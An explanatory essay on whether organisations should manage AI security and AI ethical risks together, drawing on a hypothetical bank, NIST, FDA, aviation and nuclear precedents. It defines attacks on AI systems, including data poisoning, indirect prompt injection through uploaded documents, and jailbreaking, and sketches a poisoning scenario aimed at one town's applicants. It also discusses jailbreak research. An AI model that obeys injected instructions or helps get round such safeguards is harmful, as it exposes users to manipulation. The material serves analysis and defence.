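# AI security and ethical risk management: whether to handle them together, and why they are usually kept apart

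## What AI security and ethical risk management each do

AI security means protecting an artificial intelligence (AI) system, its data and its safeguards from people who deliberately try to steal, corrupt, mislead or misuse them. Safeguards are the training, filters and rules that stop a system from producing harmful results. Ethical risk management means finding, ranking and reducing the risks that an AI system may wrong people, for example by discriminating against them, exposing their private information or showing them degrading content. Organisations that use AI generally need both but usually assign them to different teams. A security team, normally under a chief information security officer (CISO), handles AI security, while an ethics team, which many companies call the responsible AI team, handles ethical risk.

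Both fields take their method from ordinary risk management. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, ranks the risks by likelihood and severity, acts to reduce those that matter most, and monitors whether the action worked. It also gives each risk an owner, a person or team accountable for it. The organisation repeats this cycle because systems change, as do the people who use and attack them.

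The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary technical guidance, has its own version of the cycle for AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping corresponds roughly to identifying risks, measuring to assessing and tracking them, and managing to ranking and acting on them. Governing covers policies and ownership, and NIST applies it to every stage of an organisation's work, while the other three functions apply to particular systems at particular points in their life. The actions under each function are not a checklist, and they don't necessarily follow a fixed order. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, whose emblem shows the same four functions. "SI" stands for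 "super intelligence", US federal agencies' current term for AI in general.

### A bank with two AI systems

Suppose a bank runs two AI systems. One is a loan-screening model, trained on the records of past borrowers, that scores each new application and recommends approval or refusal. The other is a customer chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. The chatbot answers questions, looks up accounts and reads documents that customers upload.

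The bank's security team would check three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody sees data or copies a system without permission. The team would check whether an outsider could get the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, or reproduce the loan model by sending it thousands of made-up applications and recording the answers. Integrity means that data and outputs are what they should be, so the team would ask whether someone could tamper with the borrower records or write an application that the model wrongly approves. Availability means that the systems work when people need them. An attacker might flood the chatbot with traffic, or send it requests that use far more computing time and energy than normal ones.

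The ethics team would probably begin with the approval gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, also called the demographic parity difference. If the model recommends approval for 60% of men who apply and 48% of women, the gap is 12 percentage points. That gap alone does not prove unfair treatment, since the two groups of applicants may differ in income or debt, but it gives the team a reason to look for the cause. The team would also ask whether past borrowers had any reason to expect that their records would be used to train a model, whether refused applicants can get an explanation they can use, and whether they can appeal to a person who has the power to change the decision. The question about appeals comes from ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 of them and found calls for appeal and redress under the heading of justice and fairness,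 alongside the more familiar concern with bias.

The two teams also reason differently. Security staff tend to ask about the worst input anyone could send, while ethics reviewers tend to ask how the system treats people in ordinary use. They can also use the same word for different things, and the main example is "privacy". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST catalogue of attacks on AI and defences against them, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that researchers on such attacks say "privacy" where traditional cybersecurity would say "confidentiality". Those researchers would call it a privacy compromise if a rival copied the bank's loan model, even if no customer's information leaked. Yet the bank could keep its borrower records completely secure and still wrong the borrowers by using those records in a way they never agreed to.

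### Five kinds of attack

Five attacks appear often in the literature. The definitions below follow Vassilev and colleagues' glossary, and the bank's problems in the examples are hypothetical.

- Misleading inputs, or adversarial examples: someone alters an input so that a working model gets it wrong. Researchers have made stop signs that a vision system takes for speed limit signs. A loan applicant might discover that a few small changes to how they describe their job push the score over the threshold.
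- Data poisoning: an attacker adds or changes some of the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the bank buys records from an outside supplier, someone at the supplier could slip in false histories of repaid loans.
- Extraction of training data: an attacker prompts a generative model with chosen inputs until it reproduces pieces of what it learned from. This would matter to the bank if it had trained its chatbot on old customer conversations.
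- Hidden instructions, or indirect prompt injection: an attacker plants commands in text that the chatbot will read, such as a web page or an uploaded payslip. The attack works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the untrusted text joined together. The customer who is using the chatbot at the time may be the victim.
- Bypassing of safeguards, or jailbreaking: a user words a request so as to get round the restrictions on what the chatbot may produce, perhaps to obtain a convincing scam letter.

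Before testing for any of these, a security team writes a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. An applicant who can only submit forms and see the results is a much weaker opponent than a supplier who controls part of the training data. The team may then try the attacks itself. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs or data to make it fail.

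All five attacks involve someone who intends the result. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. This is a sensible boundary for a catalogue of attacks, but it excludes much of what the bank's ethics team looks for. For example, a loan model can learn an approval gap from decades of biased lending, with no attacker involved.

### Why "safety" confuses the debate

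AI safety overlaps with both fields, and writers disagree on what it covers. In the broadest sense, it means preventing harm caused by AI systems. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) say that safety protects the outside world from the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Their examples of safety problems include self-driving cars that hit pedestrians, toxic or misleading text, biased outputs and, in the long term, AI that escapes human control. By their definition, much of the ethics team's work counts as safety.

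Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead use intent to distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attack. They place bias under safety, giving the example of a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its built-in biases. They note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines safety more broadly, to include preventing malicious use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) separates bias from safety, listing "safe", "secure and resilient", "privacy-enhanced" and "fair with harmful bias managed" as distinct characteristics of trustworthy AI, to be balanced against one another.

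A customer might trick the bank's chatbot into writing a racist message that other customers then see. If problems are classified by intent, this is entirely a security problem. Qi and colleagues would call the broken safeguard a security failure and the harm to the message's readers a safety failure. The bank's ethics team would also consider the incident its concern, whatever it is called.

These differences can affect what regulation covers. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" regulation, assuming that it includes security, while policymakers who usually separate the two write rules that leave security out. Fairness could be left out in the same way if one side considers it part of safety and the other does not.

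The ambiguity also affects how much a study proves. Much of the literature compares safety with security or with ethics, but fairly little compares ethics with security directly. An argument for handling safety and security together may also apply to ethics, particularly if its definition of safety includes bias and toxic content, but someone has to show that it does. Qi and colleagues think risk management should draw on the fairness and privacy research communities, but they do not explicitly deal with those communities.

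### Where ethics guidelines put security

Since about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies have published many statements of principle for AI. Jobin and colleagues read 84 of them and grouped their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The other six appeared less often: beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

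Security is not one of the eleven principles, but it appears under two of them. It is grouped with related terms such as safety, protection and prevention under non-maleficence, and it appears as data security under privacy. Some of the guidelines mention malicious hacking, but the harms they specify are mostly discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily injury.

The result depends partly on how the reviewers sorted their material, so it does not show that guideline writers forgot about security. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 documents and found a combined category of reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness in 78% of them, which put it among the five most common principles. It also cites an earlier review of 36 documents, in which Fjeld and colleagues found a theme of safety and security in about 80%. But a document could enter the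 combined category by calling for reliable systems without mentioning attackers, so the 78% is not a count of guidelines that take security seriously. Private companies favoured the category most (87.5% of their documents), whereas civil society groups most often defended fairness (88.2%).

Individual guides give a clearer picture than the counts do. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, looked at six well-known ones. UNESCO's recommendation pairs safety with security and explains security as avoiding vulnerability to attack. The European Commission's expert group puts security under the prevention of harm, and the AI4People framework puts it under non-maleficence. An engineering guide from the IEEE, a professional association, discusses attacks under awareness of misuse. Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that security is usually a precondition for other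 principles and not a principle in its own right. For example, an attacker who poisons the bank's training data could introduce a bias against some group of applicants, and the bank would then violate fairness because its security failed. They add that security is necessary but not sufficient. This seems right, and the second point matters as much as the first, because a bank with flawless security may still treat its applicants badly.

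### Duties to customers and the bank's own assets

Tuovinen and Halunen also notice that the guides and the organisations differ on whom security is meant to protect. The ethics guides present security mainly as something that the deployer (the organisation using a system) owes to the people the system affects. Deployers have traditionally thought of security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their own assets. Lin and colleagues define it in this second way, and list the assets as the model, the data, the computing infrastructure, the intellectual property and the functions that the system performs. This list covers the bank's customers only in so far as the bank holds their data.

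The interests of the bank and its customers often coincide. A leak of account records hurts both, so both want to prevent one. Their interests diverge when a refused applicant asks for detailed reasons, because the bank may worry that those details would help someone game the model or copy it. They diverge further over the approval gap, which can persist for years without damaging any of the bank's assets.

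The way an organisation ranks its risks can widen this difference. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on bringing cybersecurity, privacy, AI and other technology risks together so that executives can compare them in financial, mission and reputational terms. In such a ranking, wrongly refusing an applicant counts only as much as it harms the bank. That harm may be very small if the applicant never finds out, unless the bank has made fair treatment part of its mission.

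People disagree about whether an organisation like this bank should manage AI security and ethical risks together. Some say it should, because an attack can cause the wrongs that the ethics team tries to prevent. Others would leave them to separate specialists, because resisting a determined attacker and judging whether a decision is fair take different skills and methods. A third group objects that when security priorities determine how risks are managed, organisations focus on protecting systems and neglect the people those systems may wrong.

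## The case for managing the two together

The main reason for managing AI security and ethical risks together is that each kind of risk can affect the other. The strongest version of the argument has five steps:

1. Attacks on an AI system can cause the wrongs that ethical risk management aims to prevent.
2. Ethical failings in a system can leave openings for attackers.
3. A measure that reduces one kind of risk can make the other kind worse.
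4. Two teams that assess these risks separately will therefore miss some risks, along with some side effects of their own measures.
5. So an organisation should manage the two kinds of risk together.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims that something can happen, so one clear example would establish each of them. A bank deciding how to organise its staff also needs to know how often these things happen and how much harm they do. Step 4 is an inference that holds only if the two teams tell each other too little. Step 5 adds a judgement about whether joint work is worth the time it takes from each team's own risks.

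Separate assessments might miss some attacks. Suppose the bank buys borrower records from an outside supplier, and someone there adds false defaults to the histories of people from one town. The loan model learns to refuse applicants from that town. The security team's threat model covers poisoned data, but the team looks for false histories of repaid loans, because those would lead the bank to lend money it won't get back. A few extra refusals cost the bank little. The ethics team notices the refusals but looks for the cause in past lending or local incomes, because its methods don't include checking for sabotage. Qi and colleagues cite research on poisoning attacks against particular demographic groups, so the scenario is technically plausible, but it is unclear whether anyone would attempt it.

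Ethical failings can help attackers in more ordinary ways. Lin and colleagues suggest that people who spread disinformation could exploit a model's predictable biases. At the bank, a biased loan model might favour certain postcodes. The ethics team would object because this is unfair to everyone who lives elsewhere, and a fraud investigator would object because a fraudster can easily rent a mailbox in a favoured postcode. If the bank keeps old customer conversations without good reason, it wrongs those customers and gives a thief more to steal.

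Lin and colleagues use transparency as an example of how measures can work against each other. Openness about how a model works helps people find its faults, but it may show attackers where the model is weak. Another example is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. This can make the model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. Lin and colleagues also describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a known flaw, the developers fix it, and the fix introduces new safety or security flaws.

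### Naming both objectives

Qi and colleagues make a similar case for safety and security. They mainly argue that AI risk management must explicitly name both objectives, whichever definitions people prefer. They worry that people who work towards one vaguely worded objective will overlook part of the problem. They don't call for a merged team, and they say the two objectives often require different expertise.

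One of their reasons is that a security failure can lead to a safety failure, as when someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets harmful text from it. Safety therefore often requires security, and developers have to defend their safeguards as well as build them.

Another reason is that attackers can make a rare fault common. Safety engineers can often estimate from past data how frequently a fault will occur, but those estimates become unreliable when someone knows how to trigger it. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may then occur every time. Suppose a strange combination of answers on the bank's application form makes the loan model approve anyone, and one applicant in a million gives those answers by chance. With 200,000 applications a year, the bank would expect one such accident every five years and might reasonably ignore it, but a fraudster who discovers the combination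 can use it on every application.

Qi and colleagues think that people can neglect either deliberate attacks or accidental harm by focusing on the other. An organisation preoccupied with attackers may reject a cheap measure because an adversary could get round it, even though it would prevent many accidents. For example, a skilled person can remove watermarks (hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-generated), so they are a poor defence against deception, but readers can still use them to identify AI-generated content when nobody has tried to remove them. Conversely, policymakers may write labelling rules that suit honest users and expect the same rules to stop dishonest ones.

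As evidence that developers neglect security, Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language models. The word "safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses referred to AI security. This is weak evidence, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", but it fits their broader complaint that such reports seldom examine attacks systematically.

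Qi and colleagues' causal argument covers biased and toxic outputs, which they count as safety problems, but it doesn't extend automatically to the rest of ethics. They deal with fairness and privacy mainly in a short appendix, which shows why. Definitions of fairness vary between applications and cultures, and some of them conflict. People may also have opposing interests in the outcome. An unfair hiring system can save a company money and benefit candidates who fit the usual pattern, while it disadvantages everyone else. Nearly everyone agrees that a self-driving car should not hit a pedestrian, but the bank's staff may disagree about whether a particular approval gap is wrong at all. Listing fairness as an objective would get the bank to consider it, but the bank would still need someone who could say what fairness requires.

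### Proposals for joint work

Lin and colleagues treat safety and security as separate concepts but want organisations to manage them in a unified framework. They recommend standards that cover both and want designers to consider both from the start. Red teams would look for accidental failures as well as attacks, and organisations would monitor for signs of either and respond to incidents through a single process. Their ideal team includes AI developers, safety engineers, cybersecurity experts, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists.

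Lin and colleagues' framework includes ethicists, which brings it closer to joint management of security and ethics than anything in Qi and colleagues' main argument. However, the framework is a proposal, and Lin and colleagues offer no evidence that organisations that follow it do better. They acknowledge that some measures will conflict and say these conflicts must be handled, but they don't explain who should decide or how.

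A workshop held in July 2022 by research centres at Stanford and Georgetown universities linked security and ethics more directly. It brought together security staff, academics, lawyers and government officials. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) sets out the recommendations that most participants endorsed. One was that people who study attacks on machine learning should consult those who work on AI bias. Several participants thought that, in some important respects, weaknesses in AI systems are more like algorithmic bias than like ordinary software flaws.

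Security flaws and unfair outcomes in AI models arise in similar ways. A programmer can usually correct an ordinary software flaw by changing some lines of code, but a weakness in an AI model generally comes from the interaction between its training data and the training process. To remove it, developers may have to retrain the model at considerable expense, which can make the model worse at its normal work, and sometimes they can't remove it at all. It can also be hard to say what counts as an attack. A person who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be trying to evade it or may just be shielding their eyes from the sun. The bank's approval gap likewise comes from the data rather than from any single line of code. Retraining the model to fix it may reduce accuracy, and people disagree about when the gap is a fault. Fairness researchers have long studied how poor data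 and design choices lead to failures that hurt people, and Musser and colleagues want security researchers to learn from that work.

The workshop recommended only consultation on ethics. Participants wanted closer integration between AI security and ordinary cybersecurity, which they thought could share processes for tracking and managing flaws. Jim Dempsey, one of the organisers, argued strongly against "siloing AI security in its own governance and policy vertical" in a blog post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security Risks of AI*. The workshop report also includes a warning against giving existing security teams responsibility for AI without extra training and resources.

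Consultation alone, however, may not solve one problem that Musser and colleagues describe. Designers sometimes have to trade security against performance or fairness, and the report identifies no established process for doing so. Many participants thought that designers of high-risk systems, including those for credit decisions, should disclose these trade-offs. These are expert opinions, not findings about how well any arrangement works. Still, the group included people from both fields, among them co-author Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team.

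### The medical device precedent

In US medical device regulation, a safety process existed first and regulators later had to add security. A federal regulation already required manufacturers to analyse the risks of their devices where appropriate. That analysis could have covered attackers, but the regulation did not explicitly require this.

*Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, published in October 2014 by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises devices for sale, recommends that manufacturers handle cybersecurity within the risk analysis they already have to carry out. They should identify threats and vulnerabilities, estimate how likely someone is to exploit them and how that would affect patients, and then choose suitable controls. The FDA also asks for a table that links each control to the risks it addresses.

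The guidance was not binding, but in December 2022 Congress added a section on device cybersecurity to federal law. The section took effect on 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. Companies seeking permission to sell a device must now submit information on how it meets the law's cybersecurity requirements if it contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

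A September 2022 FDA alert shows what a safety analysis could miss if it considered only accidents. Someone near a patient could have gained access to certain Medtronic insulin pumps while they were pairing with other equipment, and made them deliver too much or too little insulin. Years of normal use might never reveal this problem, because someone has to cause it deliberately. The FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths linked to cybersecurity incidents in this case or the others it lists on the same page, so the precedent is more about preventing harm than responding to it.

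Qi and colleagues conclude that the new measures were needed because manufacturers' risk assessments had not covered security concretely. This reading is reasonable and supports their advice to name both objectives. The growing connectivity of devices may also be part of the explanation, since it would probably have required regulators to say more about attackers whatever the older rules contained. The history also doesn't show how much safer patients became.

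The FDA's later guidance helps in deciding how closely to join the work. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) calls safety and security risk management "distinct but connected processes" and recommends a separate security assessment alongside the safety assessment. Safety assessors can work with the probability of a fault, while security assessors have to ask how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Manufacturers should explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment and check that a control for one kind of risk doesn't create new risks of the other kind. The FDA revised the guidance in 2025 and again in February 2026. The latest revision followed the procedure for minor changes and clarifications, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

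The FDA precedent concerns security and physical safety, which limits its use as a precedent for ethics. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA defines harm as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition excludes unfair treatment and any loss of privacy that injures nobody. A bank can copy the arrangement of two linked assessments, but it can't cite the FDA's experience as evidence that the arrangement works for discrimination.

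### Four relations between security and ethics

Engineers who design industrial plants have dealt with safety and security together for much longer than AI developers have. They often sort the links between the two into four types. The scheme was designed for accidents and sabotage, but it also works for the bank's security and ethical risks.

- Dependence: one goal can't succeed unless the other does. A refused applicant appeals, and a member of staff checks what the applicant submitted and how the model scored it. If someone can alter those records, the appeal is worthless.
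- Reinforcement: one measure serves both goals. The bank records where each batch of borrower data came from and who changed it. The security team can use the record to trace poisoned data, and the ethics team can use it to check whether the borrowers agreed to this use.
- Conflict: a measure for one goal damages the other. The bank demands a smartphone identity check before its chatbot will discuss an account. This stops some impostors, but it also shuts out customers who don't own a smartphone.
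- Independence: the two have no significant effect on each other. Encrypting the backup copy of the loan model protects it from thieves and does nothing to the approval gap.

Medical devices provide examples of both conflict and independence between risks. In 2014 the FDA warned that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device meant for emergencies. A doctor who has forgotten a password may have no time to reset it. The risks can also be independent. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device with a high software risk may have only a small cybersecurity risk because of its design, and that the reverse can also happen.

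The argument for joint management is that security and ethical risks can depend on, reinforce or conflict with each other. If most of the bank's risks turned out to be independent, its two teams could work separately and lose little. The proportion of independent risks will differ between systems. A chatbot that reads customers' documents and can look up their accounts probably has many more links between the two kinds of risk than a model that sorts internal post.

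### Three degrees of joining

People who call for joint management can mean a shared record, a joint review or a single owner. A shared record is one list of risks that both teams read and add to, with links between entries that affect each other. A joint review is one meeting at which both teams decide whether a system or a new measure should go ahead. A single owner is one executive or team accountable for both kinds of risk. An organisation can have a shared record without joint reviews, or both without a single owner.

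A shared record deals fairly well with the risks that separate teams overlook. In the example of the false defaults, the security team's entry for poisoned data would list unfair refusals as a possible consequence, and the ethics team's entry for the approval gap would list tampering as a possible cause. Whichever team saw the warning signs first would know whom to call. Nobody would need a new manager, and each team could keep its own methods. The FDA's advice to transfer security risks into the safety assessment is similar, though the agency keeps two assessments instead of one list.

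Organizations have to resolve conflicts between security and ethics, not just record them. If a security check that requires a smartphone excludes some customers, someone has to decide whether to keep the check, drop it or offer an alternative at a branch. This supports a joint review of measures that affect both kinds of risk, but not of every decision, since the ethics team has nothing to add to a discussion of how to encrypt backups.

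The five steps don't establish the need for a single owner. To justify one, an advocate would have to show that two teams with a shared record and joint reviews still leave serious risks unattended, or argue for so long that nothing gets done. They would also have to show that a merged team would not neglect whichever subject its head knew less about. Qi and colleagues warn that when people conflate safety with security, one of the two can become a low priority, and an executive who spent twenty years in security could easily give fairness too little attention.

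## The case for keeping the two with separate specialists

People who would leave AI security and ethical risks to separate specialists can accept that the two affect each other. They can agree, for example, that a poisoned loan model wrongs applicants, and still think that one group of specialists should detect the poisoning and another should judge the wrong done to applicants, because the two kinds of work are done differently.

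### Average loss and worst loss

Qi and colleagues want risk managers to cover both safety and security, but they also explain well why the methods differ. To reduce ordinary failures, a developer looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

min E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, such as a loan application, and y is the correct result for it, such as whether the applicant would repay. The model is f, so f(x) is its prediction. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. E is the average over the inputs the model ordinarily receives, and min means the developer picks the model that makes this average as small as possible.

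A developer who expects attacks has a different problem:

min E[max L(f(x + d), y)]

The new symbol d is a change an attacker makes to the input, and max means the attacker picks whichever permitted change causes the greatest loss. The threat model determines which changes are permitted. For instance, an applicant might be able to reword a job description but not change an income figure that the bank checks with the employer.

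The two formulas can rank models differently. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Model A gets 5% of ordinary applications wrong, but for 40% of applications some permitted rewording would produce a wrong decision. For Model B, the figures are 8% and 15%. Model A is better under the first formula, and Model B is better under the second.

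A one-in-a-million fault like the one described earlier shows the difference even more clearly, because it would make the bank's chatbot fail about 10 times in 10 million ordinary requests but 1,000 times in 1,000 tries by an attacker who knows the trigger. The failure rate across all of these requests would still be only about one in 9,900, which might not worry someone looking at the average.

The standards of proof also differ. Qi and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests by collecting a large set of examples and reducing its failures on that set. This reduces accidental harm, but a security researcher will often consider a defence broken once a single attack designed to beat it succeeds. Both assessments can be correct, and Qi and colleagues recommend judging such measures separately against accidents and against attacks.

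This argument compares security with safety, and ethics doesn't fit neatly into the first formula. Suppose Model B's 80 errors in every 1,000 decisions include 35 among the 100 applicants from a minority group and 45 among the other 900. The group's error rate is 35%, against 5% for everyone else, but this gap isn't visible in the overall rate of 8%. The bank could instead look for the model with the lowest error rate for its worst-treated group. That again means minimizing a maximum, but one taken over groups of people, with no attacker involved. Fairness therefore needs its own measures, which supports the specialists' case, although the difference between ethics and security isn't simply that one concerns averages and the other worst cases.

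### Secrecy and consultation

Security work often depends on keeping details from outsiders. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), an expert group that advises the agency contrasted this with safety work. Security staff normally share information about protective measures and weaknesses only with a small group, in case it reaches an adversary. Safety staff try to be open, since one plant can avoid an accident by learning what went wrong at another. Their backgrounds also differ, with security staff often coming from the military or police.

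Ethics work probably needs even more openness than nuclear safety. Borrowers can't object to a use of their records that they don't know about, and refused applicants can't appeal effectively without knowing the reasons. The bank may also want to ask consumer groups what they consider a fair lending policy. But its security team would prefer that outsiders not know which checks catch forged payslips. A team handling both jobs might carry the habits of one into the other, and either write the fairness policy without consulting outsiders or publish too much about the fraud checks.

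Separating the subjects can make it easier to be open about one of them. Qi and colleagues give an example from nuclear diplomacy. The United States often found it more feasible to share safety technology with other countries than security technology, because security details could expose weaknesses in its own systems. This required a clear distinction between safety and security, and negotiators had to take particular care in translation because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*).

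But safety work also involves sensitive information. The 2010 IAEA report warns that a safety analysis may reveal a sequence of failures that a terrorist could cause deliberately, so operators should protect such details. It also accepts that the public sometimes needs general information about security. AI developers face similar choices about what to disclose. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, with redactions and a section on their scope.

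Secrecy is therefore a good reason to restrict access to particular documents but a weaker reason to keep the teams apart, because someone who understands both subjects has to decide what to withhold. The bank could give refused applicants the main reasons for a decision and keep its fraud-check thresholds confidential, but neither team could decide well alone what to disclose.

### Testing a safeguard without judging every output

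A security researcher can study whether a safeguard works without deciding how much harm its failure would cause. Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to write messages that impersonate bank staff. A tester tries to bypass the rule 500 times and succeeds 20 times. The 4% success rate is useful even if nobody has established whether the 20 messages would fool a customer.

Qi and colleagues use this idea to defend research on jailbreaking. They argue that when someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, a safeguard has failed, and that this is a security failure even if the instructions are, as critics said, too naive to be dangerous. They expect more capable models to make the consequences of such failures worse, and want researchers to learn how to defend safeguards before that happens.

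Their expectation now looks sound. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Researchers who had waited for dangerous outputs before studying jailbreaks would have started late.

Even so, the separation is incomplete. Somebody has to decide which failures to fix first and what the safeguard should block, which depends on which outputs are harmful. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which makes sense only if someone has graded jailbreaks by severity. It also chose a wide safety margin for the model's cybersecurity filters, knowing they would block some harmless requests. A security specialist can measure how often a filter fails, but deciding how many legitimate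 users it is acceptable to inconvenience is partly an ethical question.

The distinction may also matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes, while one that followed best practice might escape liability if users broke through its safeguards. They call this area of law murky, but if they are right, a company needs to know whether a harmful output came from a missing safeguard or a broken one. It couldn't learn this from a single count of harmful outputs.

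### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has long handled safety and security separately. Safety officials enforce technical standards and operating procedures to prevent accidents and limit their damage. Security officials screen passengers and cargo, strengthen cockpit doors and put armed officers on some flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, covers security in Annex 17 of its founding convention and safety management in Annex 19. According to an ICAO conference paper, the two both aim to preserve life and property but have "their own separate logic" about causes and solutions.

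In Uniting Aviation's *Integrated Risk Management*, the ICAO officials Andreas Meyer and Catalin Radu explain part of the logic for separation. A threat depends on what someone is able and willing to do, so analysts tend to describe it in words such as "credible" rather than in numbers, and the information behind it is often confidential. Yet Meyer and Radu don't think this justifies isolated assessments. They cite the reinforced cockpit door, a security measure that later became a safety issue. When they wrote, before ICAO's 2019 assembly, the agency was building a prototype register that would list each airport's hazards and threats together.

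Nuclear safety and nuclear security have had separate regimes for longer than AI security and AI ethical risk management have existed as fields. According to the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, published jointly by two of its advisory groups in 2023, governments mostly treated nuclear safety as a domestic matter until the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Four safety conventions followed between 1986 and 1997. The main security convention, in force since 1987, initially focused on the theft of nuclear material, and governments expanded the security rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The IAEA still publishes its safety standards and security guidance in separate series. Five specialist committees and a commission support the safety standards, and one committee supports the security guidance.

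The advisers think that separate cultures for safety and security were "necessary and useful" when strengthening nuclear security became a priority. This may be the best historical argument for separate specialists, because separation lets a newer field build up its own methods and staff before it has to compete with an established one. The same argument could apply to a new ethics team in a company with a large security department. However, the advisers offer no comparison with countries that did otherwise, so this is only their judgement.

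They also think it is time for much closer coordination, and perhaps eventually a joint culture. They complain that security specialists share too little information, which leaves people with a poor understanding of the threat and makes security less effective. The IAEA safety principles already require operators to design safety and security measures "in an integrated manner" so that neither compromises the other. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), from an association of western European nuclear regulators, argues for experts from the two fields to work together. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) collects guidance and regulators' practices for doing so.

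Nuclear safety and security have been integrated more in some places than in others. In 2023, IAEA advisers listed Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries with a single regulator for both, and Australia and France among those with two. In 2009, a task force outlined a merger of the IAEA's separate publication series on the two subjects, but the merger still hadn't happened by 2023.

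The nuclear comparison probably makes joint work look easier than it would be for security and ethics. Nuclear safety and security staff both try to prevent radiation from harming people, and the 2010 report presumes that a given risk is equally acceptable whether an accident or an attack causes it. The bank's two teams have no such shared harm to prevent. One tries to stop people from tampering with the loan model, and the other may conclude that the model is unfair even when nobody has tampered with it.

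### The Llama 2 count and a 2026 system card

Specialists also fear that if two fields share a label, one of them will be overlooked. Qi and colleagues' word count of Meta's Llama 2 report supports this fear, but the count is now out of date. Meta published the report in 2023, and a system card from 2026 looks very different.

Anthropic's system card of September 2026 has a chapter on cybersecurity, which covers the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws and the strength of the safeguards against misuse of that ability. Its "Agentic safety" chapter has nine pages on prompt injection, and another chapter has seven pages on bias and integrity, including political even-handedness and elections. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for the next version, shows that Anthropic kept the same main headings in November.

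So a developer can list an attack under safety and still examine it at length. This doesn't prove that the industry has changed, because Meta and Anthropic are different companies and page counts are a poor measure of quality. The coverage may also have gaps, since the September card's contents list has no heading for privacy or the extraction of training data, although the text may discuss them.

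The card's results support separate measurement better than its headings do. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. It also says the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. If Anthropic had combined these results into one safety score, the improvement could have hidden the decline.

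Putting security and ethics under one label can also crowd out ethics. Critics feared this when the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit.

### Adversa AI's proposal to NIST

Eugene Neelou and Alex Polyakov, the founders of the Israeli start-up Adversa AI, wanted the labels to match the teams that do the work. When NIST was preparing its AI Risk Management Framework, they wrote that "very different teams with different skillsets" manage the various aspects of trustworthy AI. Neelou and Polyakov, in *Adversa's Comments for the NIST AI RMF*, proposed three groups of principles:

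- Reliable AI concerns normal conditions and includes robustness, accountability and transparency.
- Resilient AI concerns adversarial conditions and includes security, privacy and safety.
- Responsible AI concerns social norms and includes fairness, ethics and sustainability.

Under this scheme, an employee who discovers a problem can tell from its group whom to call, and nobody can assume that fairness is someone else's job. But the boundaries between the groups are questionable. Neelou and Polyakov put privacy with security and define it mainly in terms of data governance, data protection and access controls. A security team using that definition might not object if the bank used borrowers' records without their consent. Transparency is in a different group from fairness, although an applicant who is refused a loan may need an explanation to discover unfair treatment.

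Adversa AI also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells AI risk management technology and the comments promote its own report on AI security. A framework with a distinct group for adversarial conditions would help the company explain what it sells. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the founders cite no evidence that organisations manage risks better when they divide them this way. They also want NIST to explain how the different aspects overlap, and they recommend AI risk training for everyone involved in an AI project, so they aren't asking for complete separation.

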